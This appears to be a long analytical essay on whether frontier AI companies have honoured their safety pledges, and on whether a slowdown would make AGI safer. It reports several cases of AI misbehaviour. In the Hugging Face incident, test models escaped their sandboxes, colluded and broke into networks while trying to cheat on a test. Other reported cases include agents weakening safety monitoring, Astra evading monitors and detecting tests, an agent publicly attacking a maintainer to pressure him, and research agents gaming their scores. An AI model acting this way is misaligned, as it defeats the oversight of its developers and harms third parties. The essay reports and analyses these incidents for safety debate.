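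Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to stay ahead, but he expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, so he had a financial reason to stay. But he had worked there for only four months, and he still owned a stake in OpenAI.

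Several people who stayed agreed with much of this. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In his post supporting Coxon, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but he did not explain why he was staying.

Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Only the fear of competitors supports the argument that worried developers should build AGI rather than leave it to others. A company that also builds for money might continue despite good evidence that its presence was raising the risk.

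Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, after studying the risks of AI for almost seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose those risks on everyone, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence yet. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down while others continue. Some competitors appear determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so he doesn't think they would follow Anthropic's example if it stopped.

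Carlsmith expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a company with frontier models can study them, share evidence of danger and push for good regulation. But he is wary of relying on it to do these things when they would badly damage its business. He also treats his decision to work there as separate from whether the company should exist, since someone might do good safety research at a harmful company. He gives Hubinger as an example of someone he thinks is right to work at Anthropic.

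Carlsmith takes seriously several reasons for refusing such a job. A safety researcher's name may lead the public to trust a company too much. Colleagues and shares in the company may distort the researcher's judgement, and the employer may make it harder to speak openly. Anthropic already employs so many safety specialists that another one might be more useful in government or at a charity. Some people also think outsiders are better placed to campaign for limits, since AI companies have strong reasons to resist them. Carlsmith answers that a company can promote limits too, for example by sharing evidence that its own models are dangerous.

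Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024 for much the same reason as Carlsmith, but left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he still believes Amodei cares deeply about the world, but worries that good intentions can make a company less careful. If staff believe their company is safer than its rivals, they see staying ahead as a moral duty and can more easily justify compromises that help it do so. He found that Anthropic set a very high bar for any decision that might make it fall behind.

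The same belief can make a company unfair to its rivals. According to 杨's *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (2026), Zarkesh thinks Anthropic was too quick to see a competitive tactic when OpenAI voluntarily published data about how it trained its models. If OpenAI were sincere about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider whether its own advances were making the world better. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that Zarkesh also warns that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. He wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

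Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote more generally that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", Gizmodo reported. These accounts come from a handful of people, but they describe the pressure working in the same way, and they had little to gain by criticising a company where many of their friends still worked.

Most of these insiders also agree that developers have alternatives to racing other than stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies to players who would all be safer if they slowed down together, but each risk defeat by slowing down alone. The laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 letter described the same problem and asked the American government to support an international solution. A developer who sincerely argues that others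 would build AGI anyway should want an international agreement to slow down, because it would remove the need to race. A developer who made that argument but opposed any workable agreement would be making it more likely that others build AGI.

### Have safety-minded companies sped AI up or slowed it down?

To find out how much Anthropic has sped up AI, researchers would need to know what its competitors would have done without it. The companies' internal records might show whether OpenAI or Google brought forward a model, bought more chips or moved staff away from safety work because of something Anthropic released. To measure Anthropic's good influence, researchers could check whether rivals adopted its safety practices sooner than planned, and whether those practices made the rivals' models safer. Without such records, the public evidence is mainly separate events and insiders' opinions.

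Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has shown restraint. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and started a commercial rush, so Anthropic's caution probably delayed that rush by a few months at most. Carlsmith thinks the company made sacrifices in its early years to avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, which suggests that its reluctance was real.

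Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing it forward as desirable. According to 杨, Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's advances sped up the race, pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and may have helped Chinese companies, which can train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Zarkesh saw Anthropic's strategy from the inside and has since spoken to many people at other laboratories, but he does not estimate how much sooner AGI will arrive because of Anthropic's work. Carlsmith also accepts that Anthropic's researchers have accelerated AI, and cites Amodei's earlier work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

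There is also some evidence for the Race to the Top. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Axios writes that this shocked the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. A weaker company could not have found these flaws with its own model. Anthropic also committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei points out that the White House later called for similar steps across the industry.

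But an accident at a rival company may have done more than Anthropic's example to cause the wider shift towards caution. Altman began to speak of slowing down after the attack on Hugging Face in July, which he called the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally".

The difference in risk between the companies is just as hard to measure. Coxon thought that people at Anthropic understood how much was at stake, but that many at OpenAI did not. Yet Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 both companies announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Two incidents cannot show which company is safer, but they are a reason to doubt that staff concern makes a large difference to how the models behave.

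Carlsmith thinks today's AI industry would be worse without Anthropic, but adds that the comparison must also account for what its staff would be doing instead. If they had never founded or joined the company, some might have made OpenAI more careful from within or worked for governments, and there would have been one fewer competitor. If Anthropic closed now, much of its staff and computing power might go to its rivals, and closing would not recover the time lost to faster progress. Founding Anthropic could therefore have been a mistake even if closing it now would also be one. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure to continue.

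## Have the developers acted as cautiously as they said they would?

Carlsmith doubts whether Anthropic would leave the race in future if it should. But AI companies have been promising to be careful since at least 2018, and money, competition and accidents have already tested several of their promises.

### What became of the pledges to stop

OpenAI made the boldest promise. It wrote in its charter that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It suggested that this would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Anthropic arguably qualified by 2026, since Amodei thought powerful AI might be one to two years away and many of his staff had joined because of the company's caution. OpenAI kept competing. It could reply that its own models were just as advanced, or that Anthropic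 was not careful enough to deserve its help, and the charter leaves both judgements to OpenAI.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had published a new set of principles in April without the clause. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a "180-degree shift" on competition. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* says the company's focus has moved from safety and long-term risks towards social and economic questions.

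OpenAI's legal structure was also supposed to restrain it. A nonprofit controlled the business, and investors' returns were capped. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the charter clause and the cap as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap was meant to give it less reason to risk deploying something "potentially catastrophically dangerous" for profit.

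In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of building a dangerous model, so the episode doesn't directly test how OpenAI would treat a safety warning. But it suggests that a board's legal control has little effect if the staff can move the business to another company.

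OpenAI announced in December 2024 that the nonprofit would give up control, then reversed that plan in May 2025. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the new for-profit company's directors, and a safety committee kept the power to halt the release of a model, but OpenAI removed the cap on returns. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) notes that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces that change to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

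A broken promise about resources is better evidence of how a company behaves than the wording of its mission statement. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. The team broke up within a year, and Fortune reported that it had never received that share. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, later accused the company of "rewriting history" about how carefully it had released an early model in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). He feared it was moving towards releasing models unless someone could prove they were an immediate danger.

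One of OpenAI's pledges to stop has lasted better. In its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if the model still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. The April 2025 version still calls for a halt if a model reaches the critical level before OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

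In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause. In the first version, from 2023, the company accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

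Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing didn't show whether they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might never be able to meet the strictest security standards alone. These are real problems, but Anthropic could have foreseen that competitors would press ahead when it made the promise.

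People had relied on that promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that openly withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, but that outsiders must now rely on Anthropic's own judgement of what is reasonable.

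The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The first condition will seldom hold because, as Amodei himself says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second would no longer hold if even one close competitor lacked strong safety measures.

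Anthropic had also loosened a security standard eight days before putting it into effect. On 14 May 2025, it changed its policy so that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from theft. This may be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting its policy or making an excuse for weakening it.

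Google DeepMind's commitments were less definite from the start. In its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that it would put a model on hold, or take other steps, if the model became dangerous before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its precautions might depend on whether other companies took similar ones. That month Google also withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons, although DeepMind's founders had agreed to sell to Google only if military uses were banned. In March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment, but Google said that it had kept its commitments.

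Meta and xAI have shorter records. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, both promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Meta did so, and pledged to stop developing any model whose critical risks it could not reduce. xAI published a draft, missed its own deadline for the final version, and released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Musk had called for a six-month pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

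| Pledge | What the company promised | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | To stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Never used, and missing from the April 2026 principles |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) | To stop developing a model that still poses a critical risk | Kept in 2025, with more freedom to respond to competitors |
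| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | To pause training if safety falls behind | Dropped in February 2026, except for delays that depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | To put a model on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | Dependent since 2025 on what other companies do |

The three companies' reasoning about rivals is easy to understand. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without help from regulators. But competition was also the reason for making such pledges, and a promise to stop only if others do too gives the public little protection in a race.

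### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain models whose hacking ability it was testing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models escaped their isolated systems and worked together to break into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face. Many were trying to cheat on a test that they could not pass honestly.

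OpenAI had safeguards that would probably have prevented the attack, but it did not apply them to these tests. It later estimated that the setup it uses for customers can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. Its monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff had also missed warnings. One team noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how serious this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI detected the wider attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

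These were ordinary failures of communication and routine, and OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. But they happened at a company that had spent years warning about loss of control. Its most dangerous models had the weakest protection because it had designed its safeguards mainly for customers. This matters because an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would probably exist inside a laboratory before anyone released it.

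OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company had moved staff to security and alignment at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

The halt was real, but smaller training runs continued. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, eight days after writing that models of this class might have critical hacking abilities. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts had already seen the July attack as a sign of abilities at that level. Curi and colleagues report that five days after the release, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved a famous mathematical problem, although it may have trained that model before the halt.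 OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

OpenAI was also only partly open about the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Brockman avoided journalists' questions two days after the company admitted its part in the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it five weeks later, on the same day that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, released their own investigation.

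But there had been other incidents. By mid-October, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian health-insurance portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing cases that might have stayed secret, but a three-month delay is too long for people who need the warning to protect themselves. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so its reforms had not solved the problem.

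### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. It revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The April change made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The July change excluded a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic said it was clarifying what it had always meant, but both changes also ruled out ways it might have met the threshold sooner.

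In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

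The public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

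This review was part of a much closer study of Anthropic. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. When they included other developers' models in the same measurement, the figure was 1.4 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) points out that the timing was awkward because Amodei had spent the autumn asking the industry to slow down.

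The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and an outsider cannot tell which mattered more.

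METR could at least reveal that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of the August report, was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. The new terms are an improvement, and few companies in any industry let outsiders examine their main research for eleven weeks.

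Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on expectations about future models rather than on observations, so it did not concede that its August statement had been wrong. Its policy before February would have required it to have adequate safeguards or stop training. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to extra security work and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but not to an automatic halt.

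Anthropic's August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If these were the classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, the gap was still open in February 2026, when the company cited them as a success of its safety policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. Counting admitted mistakes is a poor way to compare developers, because it makes a company that publishes its failures look worse than one that hides them.

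### Two weeks and six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. He described this as an experiment and "a first small step". In the same essay, he suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to slow down so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI, he calculates, waiting 14 days each time would give humanity 84 more days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car. Häggström thinks a developer on course to destroy the world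 should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

If anything, 84 days overstates the delay, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, when Anthropic can still use its older models for research. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from going straight to work on its successor, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. The wait also gives staff time to notice if something is wrong with the model. But he has also said that full recursive self-improvement may be possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. If he is right, 14 days is very little time. He recommends that everyone wait at least four times as long.

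The other delay is more substantial. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security, fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

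A six-week delay matters when rivals are only months behind. It is also worthwhile under the rule for people now alive. If safety research lowers a 20% risk by a tenth of its value each year, six weeks of research lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point, and a reduction of less than 0.1 points would justify the wait. But someone who thinks alignment needs decades of work would see almost no benefit in six weeks.

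### Do the companies benefit from calling for restraint?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios expected critics to repeat the accusation and to say that he uses frightening scenarios as marketing (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

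The leading companies could gain from a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller rivals, especially Chinese ones. A voluntary slowdown might also delay stricter laws and let the companies recover some of their spending. The article adds that a safety pause would be a convenient excuse if AI had stopped improving, but METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions similar suspicions, including that the companies are short of computing power, but thinks they may simply be afraid of what they are seeing.

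The rules Anthropic supports are some evidence against Sacks. Amodei wants to exempt smaller companies, and cites laws in California and New York that apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them extra work. The rules would still bind Anthropic, and a rule can benefit the public even if it also benefits the company proposing it.

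Sacks thinks that Anthropic wants too much regulation, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored one of those laws, worries that AI companies want less than they say. As Curi and colleagues report, Bores wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite".

Bores's criticism fits OpenAI's earlier record. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill the following year. Brockman has also given millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state laws like Bores's and campaigned against him. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the California bill before giving it cautious support, but in 2026 it gave $20 million to a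 group that campaigns for AI regulation. The bills a company supports and the groups it funds therefore help show whether it means its calls for restraint.

Some people also saw OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack as advertising. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. This was a reasonable reaction to the first statement in July, which drew attention to how capable the models were. It fits the August report less well, because there OpenAI admitted that its staff had missed warnings and that it had left safeguards off.

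The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than anything they say, because a company that was only pretending would try to avoid them. OpenAI paused its largest training run, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of a lead that it says is only a few months long. But these sacrifices have been modest so far. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its pause, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning that Amodei announced the delay, though other news may have moved them. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes does not. The evidence makes it unlikely that the companies are purely cynical, but it does not show that any of them would stop competing to build AGI.

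### What a record can show before a catastrophe

None of the companies has caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence of how safe they are. Suppose they have released 30 frontier models and each carried a 2% chance of catastrophe. They would still have had a 55% chance of getting through all 30 releases without one, or a 21% chance if the risk had been 5% each time. Nobody would be left to look back on the worst outcome, so a developer's record would look clean until it happened. Past models were also weaker than AGI would be, and a company that is safe with weak models may not know how to control a strong one.

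Smaller failures are more informative. Airlines and regulators study near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from alone, and the AI incidents of 2026 can be used the same way. They show how long a company takes to notice that its agents have escaped, whether a warning reaches someone with the power to act, and how soon the people affected are told. OpenAI did badly on all three counts in the summer of 2026, though it was frank about the Hugging Face attack afterwards. Anthropic has let outsiders look for its failures, but it decides how much of their findings the public can see.

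The companies have mostly kept their promises to publish reports or admit evaluators, which are easy to keep and check. They have weakened or abandoned several promises to stop, usually because of competition and before anyone could hold them to the commitment. Their halts came after an accident or by their own choice and lasted weeks or months. This record is a reason to expect moderate caution from them when it delays them by weeks. It is little help in predicting what they would do if stopping meant losing AGI to a rival. None of them has had to make that choice yet, and they might face it only once.

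## Would extra time make AGI safer?

The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 gave staff a few weeks or months to fix known security problems. Because people die while they wait for AGI, a delay of several years would be worthwhile only if researchers could use it to lower the risk of catastrophe.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he wondered what anyone would do with the extra time. That year's models could do little serious deception or hacking, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

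Researchers now have more failures to study. In one case, a volunteer maintainer of a popular software library rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. Anthropic (2026) describes the incident alongside simulations in which its researchers looked for dangerous behaviour in models from six developers.

But the comparison with bacteria probably goes too far. In 2017, researchers used video games and simulated robots to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that later made chatbots follow instructions. Other useful work, such as improving computer security or writing regulations, didn't need strong models either. A pause in 2023 could therefore have been useful, though researchers could not have used it to study the failures of 2026.

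thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a more detailed plan by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%. Thomas would use slower development to improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He would also give outside auditors practice at examining AI companies, investigate individual incidents in depth, put much more AI to work on alignment, and prepare for engineered diseases. Some of these tasks, such as training auditors, take months or years however much computing power is available.

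How long a delay should last depends partly on who does the alignment research, so people who agree on slowing AI down may want very different delays. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do most of the research, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. A few years might then make a large difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even the smartest people alive can't solve alignment, so they would use a ban to find ways to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to invent the enhancement before the enhanced people could do the research. Copying human brains into computers could let researchers work at machine speed, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that technology.

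### Why developers cannot yet rely on their methods

Pachocki considers generalisation the fundamental problem of alignment. A model learns values in training and must then apply them in situations that training did not cover. More capable models work in stranger settings, often alongside other AI systems, so their behaviour is harder to predict. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI.

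Developers mainly use two methods to teach a model values. One rewards the model during training when its actions fit written principles, usually as judged by another AI. Pachocki says this can work very well on average but is brittle, because the training cannot include every situation. The other builds on the good behaviour the model has already absorbed from human writing, for example by training it on carefully chosen texts. Enough later training on very hard tasks can undo that behaviour, because the model may learn to turn well-meaning thoughts into excuses for whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent hacking incidents involving another company's model.

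Since neither method is reliable, developers need good ways to check the results. OpenAI's main check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If developers reward only the final result, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, largely to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look better.

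Pachocki gives three reasons why this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down.

GPT-6 Astra behaved better in tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions but could evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. According to Transformer, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said there is "no good substitute now" for this kind of monitoring.

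The better behaviour is also hard to interpret, because Astra often detects when it is being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release, found its tests less useful for this reason. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI may have trained away individual faults without fixing the underlying problem. It cites simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when the limits on its internet access were ambiguous.

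Older safety findings sometimes still hold for newer models. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* notes that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring written reasoning hold for GPT-5.5, which is far more capable than the models Google tested. But GPT-5.5 came out only about five months before Astra, so a method that works on one generation may be much weaker on the next.

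Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He does not call for an immediate stop, and "much longer" does not specify a date. OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he thinks a company cannot otherwise stay at the frontier. He wants developers to steer automated research towards alignment and to slow down when they need to.

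His warning is credible because his own company would have to slow down, but his essay also gives a reason to doubt that time alone would be enough. If researchers need more powerful AI to develop a good theory of generalisation, they might spend a long pause without the AI they most need.

### How fast is safety research progressing?

If AI systems can do safety research, even a short delay could allow a great deal of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in a small open model, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the scores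 and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also improved results on tests the agents had not seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas.

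The agents also cost only about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which agents worked for 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and almost matched the performance of a model trained on correct answers.

The fixes may have had side effects. The small models got worse at following exact instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The tests were too small to rule out chance in any single case, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

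In these experiments, a strong AI corrected much weaker ones. With superintelligence, people or weaker AI systems would have to correct something stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker AI could correct a stronger one, by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Opus scored 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive, but Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet, so the result is little evidence about a system far more capable than its teacher. The team also did not check whether the improvements in any of their experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and Pachocki expects good behaviour to break down under such training.

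Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. A fault that appears only after an AI has worked for several days would take far longer to study, however fast the researcher. The agents cheated on 39 of their 1,601 methods, usually by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The monitors caught these cases, but a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

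AI is much worse at choosing which safety research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. It then tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored much higher than the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

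The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. Before they discussed the proposals, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong calculated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model also did very little thinking. The result is still a good reason not to leave the choice of research to AI yet, but it does not show that AI cannot judge research well.

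Current AI can speed up work on a known problem once people have built a good test for it. It is less able to help with problems that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure, which may matter most for superintelligence. People could use a delay to find such problems and build tests for them.

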